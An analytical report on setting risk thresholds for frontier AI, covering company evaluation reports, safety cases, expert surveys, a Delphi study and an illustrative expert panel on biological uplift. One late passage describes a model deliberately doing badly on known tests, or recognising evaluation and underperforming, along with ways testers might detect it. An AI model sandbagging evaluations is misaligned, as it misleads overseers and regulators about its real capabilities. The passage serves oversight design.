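Even good test results are of limited use if nobody explains how they support a conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified their judgements about several models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model was on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI described, but OpenAI did not explain why it placed the model just below the threshold. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern but mostly did not explain what the cut-off scores on its tests meant.

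The companies may have been right about these models. One reader replied that high standards for calling a model dangerous are defensible if tests greatly overstate how useful models are in practice, and the results of Hong's trial, published later, fit that view. But the companies could have made this argument themselves. Stein-Perlman mainly asked them to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which would take little effort.

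Weak elicitation made the reports harder to interpret. Google DeepMind first reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the same model scored about 0.72.

GRADE's evidence tables are a partial remedy. For each outcome, raters record the studies, the size of the effect and the level of certainty, and explain in footnotes why they raised or lowered the certainty level. A company that completed such a table for "helps a novice make a known biological weapon" would have to state which tests it counted and how far each was from the real task. Outsiders could then see exactly where they disagreed with the company's judgement, though the table would not make that judgement correct.

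### Confidence in a safety case

GRADE raters assess the evidence for one outcome at a time, but a claim that a model is safe usually depends on several steps. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The overall claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on narrower claims, each needing its own support. One of these is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting.

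Assessors look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt any part of the argument, and try to resolve them. They can also assign a probability to each part and combine the results. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of an argument with seven components that all had to hold. To have 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If assessors were 95% confident in each component, their confidence in the whole fragment would be only about 70%.

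Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify 99.3% confidence in claims about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more than seven components. Independent lines of argument could help. If two separate arguments each had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 99%. This works only if the arguments do not share a weakness, as they would if both relied on the same poorly elicited tests.

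Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise to make the probabilities reproducible. Lorenz and Fritz later did much the same, and in both cases the models risk sharing the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues concluded that confidence is hard to quantify but that trying to can still improve a safety case, because it makes people look for weak points. They also recommend that people from outside the company search for defeaters.

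Safety cases show how a whole argument fits together, including steps nobody has tested. GRADE's four levels are less precise than probabilities, but researchers have measured how consistently people apply them. A company could use both by grading the evidence for each factual claim in its safety case and treating every claim with low or very low certainty as an open defeater. GRADE has no rule for turning "low certainty" into a percentage, and with this approach assessors would not need one.

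## Expert surveys and Delphi studies on AI risk

AI researchers already collect expert judgement formally, though mostly from larger groups than a medical panel and on broader questions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. It asked for their views on 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Later projects have dealt with thresholds and the size of the risks.

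### A survey about thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take a survey on thresholds, and 166 (44%) took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network of experts that advises the OECD, and the rest were AI researchers from outside the network. Participants rated each of 98 statements once, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could skip any question, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end.

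On average, participants opposed letting companies set their own thresholds, as they do now, and disagreed with this more than with any other statement in the survey.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and people the risks would affect | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
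| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement about panels did not specify how members would weigh evidence, vote or handle a split. Participants who agreed with it wanted more groups to share the decision but may have had very different procedures in mind.

Participants agreed that thresholds need to be justified (1.42) but were lukewarm about most ways of justifying them. For capability thresholds, they preferred threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to harm (1.05), to uplift studies (0.61). For risk thresholds, these experts gave only mild support to surveys of experts (0.63), and they rated limits borrowed from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) about the same. They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02).

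Respondents worried most about conflicts of interest (1.54) and companies playing down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). They also agreed that people lack reliable ways to estimate the risks (1.23), that current capability evaluations are too limited (1.21), and that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target (1.20).

An average rating near zero can mean that participants were indifferent or that they were split. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are, helps distinguish the two. If half the participants chose 1 and half chose −1, the standard deviation would be 1. The most divisive statement, with a standard deviation of 0.97, was that some thresholds should depend on how much computing power developers used to train a model. The next was that capability thresholds should determine whether a company pauses development (average 0.50, standard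 deviation 0.96). Participants agreed more readily on milder steps, such as adding safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold (average 1.23).

People from the private sector agreed less than everyone else that a company should notify an independent public body when its model crosses a capability threshold (an average of 0.50 compared with 1.33). They also agreed less that the limits of current evaluations make such thresholds hard to set (0.67 compared with 1.46). This resembles the gap between surgeons and other doctors, but the evidence is thin. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are multiples of one-twelfth, so the comparison may rest on as few as 12 people, some of whom may work for firms that do not develop AI.

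Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not explicitly ask whether thresholds are the right tool, and that the survey may have implied that they are. Some participants questioned this anyway, as did experts at a November 2024 meeting where the researchers presented early results. According to the OECD (2025), people at the meeting thought a threshold could suit cases where danger rises steeply past some point, as with speed limits for cars, but might not suit others. Some also wanted to separate the question of how much risk to tolerate from the question of how large the risk is.

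Participants could explain their answers in writing but could not discuss them with one another. One statement was that thresholds should be "future-proof", which the questionnaire defined as periodically updated. Schuett and colleagues note that people could also take the term to mean thresholds that hold up as technology changes, which is nearly the opposite. The statement had one of the highest average scores in the survey (1.47), but we cannot tell how many participants agreed with each meaning. A meeting like those held by RAND/UCLA panels might have exposed the confusion.

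### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The largest Delphi exercise on AI risk described here, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), had 272 participants from 37 countries. It ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 participants (79%) completed all three. The researchers recruited people by email, through referrals and through a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Only nine reported working at a frontier AI company, so the people closest to the newest models had little influence on the results.

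The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to "dangerous capabilities", abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons development that could cause mass harm. Participants rated only the risks on which they had expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They saw a summary of the group's ratings and its anonymous comments before revising their answers.

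Participants on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new efforts were made. The table shows the five risks they expected to be most severe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
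| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Catastrophic" can mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Taken literally, the scale equates one death with a $100,000 loss. An expert who expected a cyberattack to cost $150 billion and kill nobody would have to call it catastrophic, so 21% is not an estimate of the chance that a million people will die.

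Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions of the severity levels could move a risk across the 10% line, which they chose for comparison and do not regard as an objective limit. People who tested an early version of the survey thought $10 billion was too low a bar for catastrophe, since some harms already cost more than that each year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. With the lower bar, more than 18 risks might have passed 10%. Sampling error also matters for false information, whose interval extends below 10%. A different group of similar experts might have put that risk below the line.

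The percentages are averages, which a worried minority can pull up. The average would be 20% if every expert put a risk's chance of causing catastrophe at 20%, but also if four-fifths of them said 5% and the rest said 80%. The median, which a RAND/UCLA panel uses, would be 20% in the first case and 5% in the second. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

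Forecasters have tended to give lower risk estimates than subject experts. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though the tournaments defined catastrophe more extremely, for example as 800 million deaths. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be most worried about their own field. Khodyakov and colleagues recount that Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's creators, thought "extreme specialists" might make poor panellists and preferred people with broader knowledge.

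One result points the other way. When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to pick their top three concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, but its severity rating from people with expertise in it was only the 20th highest. The questions differ, so this is weak evidence about specialists, but it is a reason not to assume they always exaggerate.

In later rounds, the survey software filled in each participant's earlier answers. This saved time but made leaving a rating unchanged the easiest choice. By contrast, RAND/UCLA panellists must rate every scenario afresh.

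### What counts as consensus

Saeri and colleagues used no consensus rule for the severity of the risks. They reported averages and distributions instead, because they thought the usual cut-offs did not suit ratings spread across five levels. They did use a consensus rule for two other questions, which asked how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk and which groups were responsible for addressing it. Participants answered these on a scale from 1 to 5.

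The paper gives three versions of the rule, all of which require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, whereas the supplement sets this figure at 50%. The chart captions mention only the 90% requirement. The table applies the three versions to two invented sets of 100 ratings.

| Requirement | 55 fives, 37 fours, 8 threes | 25 fours, 40 threes, 35 twos |
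|---|---|---|
| 90% within one point of the median | Consensus | Consensus |
| Also more than 50% on the median | Consensus | No consensus |
| Also more than 60% on the median | No consensus | No consensus |

The requirement about the exact median is easier to meet at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, at least half the ratings must be 5, because no rating can be higher, whereas the share of threes can be much smaller when the median is 3. This may partly explain why Saeri and colleagues found consensus in 81% of cases with a median vulnerability of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of cases with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They interpret the pattern as greater agreement about who is highly vulnerable, which may also be true.

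Other Delphi researchers use different rules. Nello's study of RNA medicines required 75% agreement. Khodyakov and colleagues give the example of requiring 75% of ratings to be above 7 on a nine-point scale. Suppose nine panellists rate a procedure 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Only a third of the ratings are above 7, so under that rule there is no consensus. A RAND/UCLA panel with the same ratings would call the procedure appropriate, without disagreement.

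The word "consensus" is hard to interpret on its own in a Delphi study. Khodyakov and colleagues list sensitivity to how researchers calculate consensus among the method's limitations, and report that the choice of rating scale can also affect the result. Extra rounds can cause more people to drop out, and can create a false consensus if panellists move towards the group just to finish. Some versions of Delphi avoid the pressure to agree. In a "policy Delphi", organisers recruit up to 50 people with opposing views and ask them to assess the likely effects of different options. "Dissensus" Delphi studies look for areas of disagreement.

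The OECD's experts on the future of AI considered this problem at their November 2024 meeting. Some wanted a clear process for handling internal disagreements. One participant suggested publishing the distribution of responses instead of relying on consensus, as the organisers of the European endoscopy panel did.

### Expert estimates in a risk model

Experts can also estimate the separate steps that lead to a harm, and researchers can then combine the estimates in a model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities, such as the quality of the phishing emails an AI model writes, and whose arrows show which quantities affect others. Each node has a probability for every possible state, and the software updates the probabilities throughout the network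 when someone adds new evidence.

Evidence about AI-assisted attacks is often sparse, so Jackson and colleagues suggest starting with expert estimates and updating them as data arrive. They would give each estimate a weight, as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of a model's phishing emails are as good as a professional criminal's, and the estimate counts as 10 observations, or 3 good emails out of 10. Testers then examine 40 emails and find 20 good ones. The updated estimate is

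(3 + 20) / (10 + 40) = 46%.

If the expert's estimate had counted as 100 observations, the result would be (30 + 20) / (100 + 40) = 36%.

This difference affects the network's later estimates. If good emails fool 10% of recipients and other emails fool 2%, the model's emails will fool 0.46 × 10% + 0.54 × 2% = 5.7% of recipients in the first case and 4.9% in the second. A real network would have many more steps, so errors could accumulate, but researchers could see which estimates affected the result most and collect better data on those.

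Jackson and colleagues propose weighting experts' estimates by how confident the experts are. This could make the combined estimates worse, because Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which weighting answers by people's own confidence produced less accurate results than treating everyone equally. It might be better to weight experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers, as in the test that Lorenz and Fritz suggest.

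Experts may also help decide which nodes to include and how to connect them. If they all overlook a route to an attack, better estimates for the other routes will not reveal it. But such omissions are easier to find in a network than in a single overall rating, because an outsider can see from the diagram what is missing.

Jackson and colleagues chose this approach partly because of weaknesses they found in companies' cybersecurity thresholds. Most are yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities, and they are worded as vaguely as the companies' other thresholds. A few companies have used numbers. The AI developer Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs for finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks,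 but the company later removed this figure. Numbers like these would let experts estimate how likely a model is to cross the threshold, which they cannot easily do for "meaningful help".

A Bayesian network would not show how much risk is acceptable. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a session at the AI Action Summit where participants from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries also discussed this question. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to about one in a billion per flight hour. Participants pointed out that AI developers have little data on past incidents, though someone replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. Participants also warned that a precise number can conceal the value judgements behind it.

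### Comparison with a medical panel

The three projects resemble a RAND/UCLA panel in different ways.

| | RAND/UCLA panel | Threshold survey | Delphi study | Bayesian network proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 7 to 15 | 166 | 272, with 34 to 163 per risk | Not fixed |
| What they judge | Often hundreds of precise scenarios | 98 general statements | 24 broad risks under two assumptions | Probabilities of separate steps |
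| Rounds | Two, sometimes three | One | Three | Depends on the method of collecting estimates |
| Discussion | Meeting of one or two days | None | Anonymous written comments | Depends on the method of collecting estimates |
| Treatment of disagreement | A fixed rule can make the verdict "uncertain" | Standard deviations | Consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility, but not for severity | Uncertainty becomes part of the result |

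In a larger group, one unusual person has less influence on the result, and researchers can compare subgroups, such as people inside and outside the private sector. But 272 people cannot hold a useful discussion in one room. As a compromise, RAND researchers have built an online system called ExpertLens. Panellists rate the items, compare their answers on a moderated and partly anonymous discussion board, and then rate them again, usually within four weeks.

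The Delphi study differs from medical panels most in what its experts rate. Its category "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both government weapons programmes and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. Two experts could rate it differently because one was thinking of a government and the other of a lone criminal. Saeri and colleagues say that finer categories would have been too much work for participants. Each risk already required about 30 answers on its severity, the groups and industries it threatened, and who was responsible for dealing with it. A medical panel can rate 2,000 scenarios partly because it needs only about a dozen people to spend several days on them.

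One advantage of broad questions is that the answers may stay useful for longer. Saeri and colleagues published their results in June 2026, seven months after the final round. A rating of a particular model could be out of date by then, but experts' views about who should be responsible for AI risks would probably still hold. Simulated panels like those Lorenz and Fritz tested could shorten the delay if they proved reliable.

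Schuett and colleagues describe their survey as the first on thresholds for advanced AI. Experts in that survey and in the Delphi study did not rate whether a particular ability, used by a particular kind of attacker against particular safeguards, called for further action. Such a rating would be the closest equivalent to a medical panel's judgement of appropriateness. The Bayesian network proposal has more detailed components, but its output would be an estimate of risk.

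Researchers on both completed projects have called for work that would bring the field closer to such ratings. Schuett and colleagues recommend developing a structured process for creating panels with members from government, industry and civil society. Saeri and colleagues suggest one Delphi study to agree on a better scale of harm and another to rate how well different safeguards work. For disagreements that a Delphi study cannot settle, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on research that tests those views.

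## Designing a threshold panel

A panel that rated AI models the way doctors rate operations would have to judge whether a company may release a model that has specified safeguards and gives people a specified amount of dangerous help. The panel in this section is an illustration, and its members, scenarios and ratings are invented. It considers only the danger that a model helps novices make a known biological weapon.

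### The scenarios

The organisers combine three features:

- uplift: how many novices in every 100 complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous laboratory work when they use the model with its filters off (fewer than 10, 10 to 25, or more than 25)
- safeguards: basic (the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests), filtered (the developer also runs classifiers that block them) or restricted (the developer also checks users' identities, and outside testers have tried and failed to get past the protections)
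- weights: closed (the model runs only on computers the developer controls) or open (anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model)

In every scenario, 5 novices in 100 complete the work with the internet alone, close to the 6.6% in Hong's trial. The organisers fix this baseline because a shifting one can hide a growing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who compare a new model with their previous one or with competitors' models. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, and each passes because 10% is a small increase, the risk triples in twelve releases.

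The three features give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios, but six of them are redundant. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without classifiers or identity checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing, so the three safeguard levels make no difference there. Similarly, Fitch and colleagues recommend leaving out a detail, such as how strongly a patient's heart pumps, where it could not affect the decision. Merging the nine open-weight scenarios into three leaves 12.

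A list of 12 scenarios leaves room for more detail. Repeating it for each combination of three kinds of attacker and three kinds of danger would produce 108 scenarios, still only about half the length of the gallbladder list. The organisers might also add scenarios for models used only inside a company, since Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

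The definitions need more care than in medicine. Medical panellists imagine an average patient, but the average person with access to a model doesn't want to hurt anyone. The harm would come from a few unusual people, so the organisers have to specify how much time, money and persistence the attacker has. Otherwise, one panellist may picture a bored teenager and another a well-funded cult.

### Two sets of ratings

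Nine members rate each scenario from 1 to 9, with high ratings favouring release. They count benefits and harms to everyone and ignore the developer's revenue, much as doctors on medical panels ignore cost. The table shows their second-round ratings for two scenarios, both with closed weights and the middle level of uplift.

| Seat | Filtered | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist who runs a high-containment laboratory | 7 | 8 |
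| Analyst of past biological attacks | 3 | 7 |
| Epidemiologist who has managed outbreaks | 3 | 7 |
| Independent evaluator of AI models | 5 | 7 |
| Information security specialist | 2 | 2 |
| Scientist from an AI developer | 8 | 9 |
| Drug researcher who uses AI models | 8 | 8 |
| Risk analyst from the nuclear industry | 7 | 8 |
| Member of the public | 2 | 6 |
| **Ratings in order** | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 2, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 |
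| **Median** | 5 | 7 |
| **Ratings of 1–3 and of 7–9** | 4 and 4 | 1 and 7 |
| **Verdict** | Uncertain, with disagreement | Appropriate |

In the filtered scenario, four members think release would do more harm than good and four think the opposite. Under the classic rule, this split is disagreement, so the verdict would be "uncertain" regardless of the median.

In the restricted scenario, the security specialist still chooses 2, but the panel's verdict is "appropriate". The ratings also meet the method's definition of agreement, which allows up to two of nine members to rate outside the three-point region containing the median. The specialist could have chosen any rating from 1 to 7 without changing the median.

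Both verdicts are about scenarios rather than real models. When a company finishes a model, testers measure its uplift, check its safeguards and look up the verdict for the scenario it fits, just as researchers used cataract patients' charts to match them to scenarios.

### The default when a panel is uncertain

In medicine, a panel's rating of "uncertain" leaves the decision to the doctor and patient. A European panel on repeat operations for torn knee ligaments explained in *Management of anterior cruciate ligament revision in adults* that the rating was not a negative recommendation and did not rule out surgery. US heart specialists used "uncertain" when they needed more research or more information about the patient, according to *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States*. In 2013 they changed the label to "may be appropriate".

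If an AI panel adopted the same convention, "may be appropriate" would leave the company to decide about its own product. A patient can refuse an operation, but the people an attack might hurt would have no part in the company's decision. Somebody therefore has to decide what happens after an uncertain verdict. If the company must wait, any three of the nine members can stop a release the other six want. If it may go ahead, any three can let through a release the other six consider dangerous, because three high ratings turn "inappropriate" into "uncertain".

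The better default depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose holding back a safe model does 1 unit of harm to society and releasing a dangerous one does 50. If *p* is the chance the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from holding it back and 50*p* from releasing it. The two are equal when *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. A four-to-four split among experts does not mean the chance of danger is 50%, but it would be hard to interpret as a chance below 2%. This is the case for caution, and Raman and colleagues likewise recommend that people setting thresholds "err on the side of safety" when data are limited.

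This argument depends mostly on the number 50. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would hold a model back only if it were more likely than not to be dangerous. Experts also disagree about AI so much that many verdicts could be uncertain, and under a strict default, researchers and patients would then wait for useful models because of dangers that might not exist.

A default can be a partial restriction. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, an operator may run the plant but must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An uncertain verdict on an AI model could similarly require the company to adopt the next level of safeguards. In the example, the company could not release the model with filters alone but could release it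 under restricted access, which the panel rated appropriate.

This works for closed weights because the company can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model later. Nobody can recall open weights, so the default for them should be stricter. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

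The organisers should announce the default for uncertain verdicts before anyone rates a scenario, because once people know which company's model has received one, an argument about the rule becomes an argument about that company. An uncertain verdict should also have an expiry date and a list of the evidence that might settle it. Fitch and colleagues point out that researchers can use uncertain ratings to see where a trial would be most valuable, and a new uplift study might be similarly valuable for the filtered scenario.

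### Medians and rare catastrophes

In the restricted scenario, the median has a different weakness. Suppose the security specialist chose 2 because a dishonest employee could copy the model's weights, and the filters and identity checks would then protect no one. The other eight members know more about viruses, outbreaks or drugs than about theft, and may not have considered this risk. Taking the median discards the only rating that reflects it.

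Discarding unusual ratings makes sense when most of them are mistakes. It is riskier when the main concern is a rare catastrophe, because one member who knows how a catastrophe could happen may be better informed than eight who do not. Suppose eight members put the yearly chance of catastrophe after release at 1 in 100,000 and the ninth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 900, more than a hundred times higher.

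Real estimates are skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Using the mean would cause the opposite problem by giving one extreme estimate too much influence. If the ninth member said 99%, the mean would be at least 11% whatever the other eight said. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Organisers who followed the usual advice to avoid people with rigid views might exclude people at both ends of this range.

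The same survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Either way, the organisers can shift the ratings by deciding how much familiarity with AI safety panellists need.

Publishing every rating would help, as medical researchers have done. A Dutch panel on a technique for imaging heart arteries put its members' scores online. Its paper, *Appropriate use criteria for optical coherence tomography guidance in percutaneous coronary interventions*, advises readers to treat the scores as a continuum because the division into three categories might be arbitrary. Fitch and colleagues describe a Swiss website on back surgery where a doctor could answer six questions about a patient and see how many panellists had chosen each rating.

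But readers who see a published 2 learn only that a panel member was worried. The panel could add a minority-report trigger: whenever it rated a scenario appropriate but a member had chosen 1, 2 or 3, that member would describe the route to harm, and someone with the relevant expertise would have to answer in writing before the verdict took effect. Reviewers with security clearance could handle any details that would help an attacker, while the public would learn only that an objection existed and whether anyone had resolved it.

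In the example, the reviewers would find out how many employees can reach the weights and whether one person could copy them alone. The specialist might raise their rating if the company's controls were good, and others might lower theirs if the controls were poor. If two of the members who chose 7 switched to 3, the ratings would be 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median would still be 7, but the panel would disagree and the verdict would become uncertain.

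A low rating from one member should require an answer but should not block a release. If each of the nine members independently had a 5% chance of giving a low rating through error or habit, at least one would do so in about 37% of scenarios. The panel would approve very little if every member had a veto, but reviewers could deal with that many objections if each objector named a route to harm specific enough to check.

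### Expert judgement and political judgement

A patient who has heart surgery takes the risk and gets most of the benefit. When a company releases a model, the company and its users get most of the benefit, while the victims of an attack might never have used the model and might not even live in a country where the company sells it.

A rating of total benefit and harm ignores whether the people harmed are the ones who benefit. Suppose a model is worth $20 a year to each of 50 million users, or $1 billion in total, but adds 0.02 expected attacks a year that would each kill 1,000 people. If a government values a life at $10 million, the 20 expected deaths a year amount to $200 million of harm, a fifth of the benefit. A panellist could reasonably rate the model's release 8 on a 9-point scale. But a surgeon may not operate on one person to help another without the first person's consent, however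 favourable the ratio, and many people would want a similar limit on AI companies. Others would reply that societies accept cars and chemical plants based on similar calculations.

Experts in virology or computer security have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. In a short essay, *The Threshold Problem*, Freese (2026) argues that numbers can help people understand risk but that deciding what risk others must live with is political. The Commons committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable.

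Medical panels already divide the work similarly by leaving cost to a later discussion. An AI panel could divide it earlier by asking its experts only for factual estimates of how often a novice with the model would succeed, how often the filters would fail, and how many people would try. Elected officials would set the acceptable level of risk and the default.

This would also show why the panel split four to four on the filtered scenario. If the epidemiologist and the drug researcher both put the chance of an attack at 1 in 2,000 a year but rate the scenario 3 and 8, more testing would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the likelihood. If the security specialist estimated 1 in 50 and the developer's scientist 1 in 20,000, better evidence might resolve much of their dispute. A single rating from 1 to 9 does not distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

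In the 1970s, supporters of a "science court" wanted expert judges to hear opposing scientists on disputed facts and leave policy to others. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) points out that it is very hard to demonstrate that something has no effect. If an opponent of apple juice claimed that drinking five gallons a year was harmful, the judges could struggle to rule it out. They would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and that decision depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Heather Douglas rejects the ideal of value-free science.

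The same problem would arise when experts decided whether a model's uplift was "fewer than 10 in 100". The best solution is to let officials also choose the burden of proof before testing starts. They might require testers to be 95% confident that the true figure is below 10 in 100. The choice of tests and the wording of scenarios would still involve some value judgements, so facts and values would not be fully separated. They would still be separated more clearly than they are now, when company executives decide both.

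### Companies that withhold evidence or train for the test

A surgeon gains little by hiding trial results from a panel, since other hospitals can run their own trials, but an AI company often holds the only good evidence about its model. The Commons committee notes that the UK's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither disclosure of incidents nor access to models before release. The committee recommends legal powers, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and better protection for whistleblowers.

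A panel without such powers could still give companies a reason to share evidence by placing each model in the most dangerous scenario that the available evidence does not rule out. If a company kept its uplift study private, the panel would treat its model as one that helps more than 25 novices in 100, and the company could improve that verdict only by sharing the study. This rule would be hard on small developers that cannot afford a large trial, so a public body might have to pay for some of the testing.

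A company could also train a model to do badly on a known test. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game thresholds or definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. Testers can look for this by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often. If a model answers 15% of the published biology questions correctly but 55% of new questions of equal difficulty, the developer should have to explain the gap. New questions would not catch a model that recognises when it is being tested and does badly on every test, so testers would also need access to training records and to versions of the model without safety training.

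Safety margins offer some protection against both problems. The European Union's code of practice requires a margin to allow for weak testing, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often lack one. In the example, the testers might increase any measured success rate by half. If 8 novices in 100 succeeded with a model, the rate would be treated as 12 in 100, and the model would move from the lowest level of uplift to the middle one. The size of the margin is also a matter of judgement, and a very large margin would put nearly every model in the highest level.

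### Company judgement, numerical limits and laws

A panel is one of several ways to draw the line, and each of the others does something better.

Companies can decide fastest and with the most information, as OpenAI did with Astra. Their staff can also change their minds as soon as a new attack appears, while a panel's scenarios may not cover it. But outsiders cannot easily compare companies' standards. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers use thresholds as points at which to stop, while others use them to trigger successively stronger safeguards.

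A company could keep the final decision and still use a panel. The Dutch heart panel accepted that doctors would sometimes have good reasons to perform a procedure it had rated "rarely appropriate", and advised them to document the exception clearly. Similarly, an AI company that released a model against a panel's verdict could publish its reasons. This would preserve the company's speed and flexibility but do little to restrain one that did not mind criticism.

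Numerical risk thresholds are useful because people can compare them and add them up. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and every manufacturer has to meet it. Adding up risks can also reveal a combined risk that a panel could miss. If a panel considered five dangers separately and accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster for each, it would be accepting a total risk of about 1 in 200 a year. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly leave out the step of adding up risks or do not explain it.

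The weakness of a numerical limit is the quality of the risk estimates. Raman and colleagues observe that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad plausible range. If the range for a model runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the estimate can't show whether the model exceeds the limit, and people who see only the midpoint may think the estimate is more precise than it is. Jackson and colleagues also note that no published set of thresholds is accepted by everyone, and they recommend combining capability tests with analysis of attackers and of the likely damage. A panel and a numerical limit work well together because the panel can supply some of the estimates and the limit can give its members a shared standard.

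Laws have a legitimacy that experts and companies lack, and they bind companies that would ignore a voluntary verdict. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom presented an expert panel's recommendations to California on catastrophic AI risks (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). According to *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as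 Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December, would go further and ban the most dangerous systems outright.

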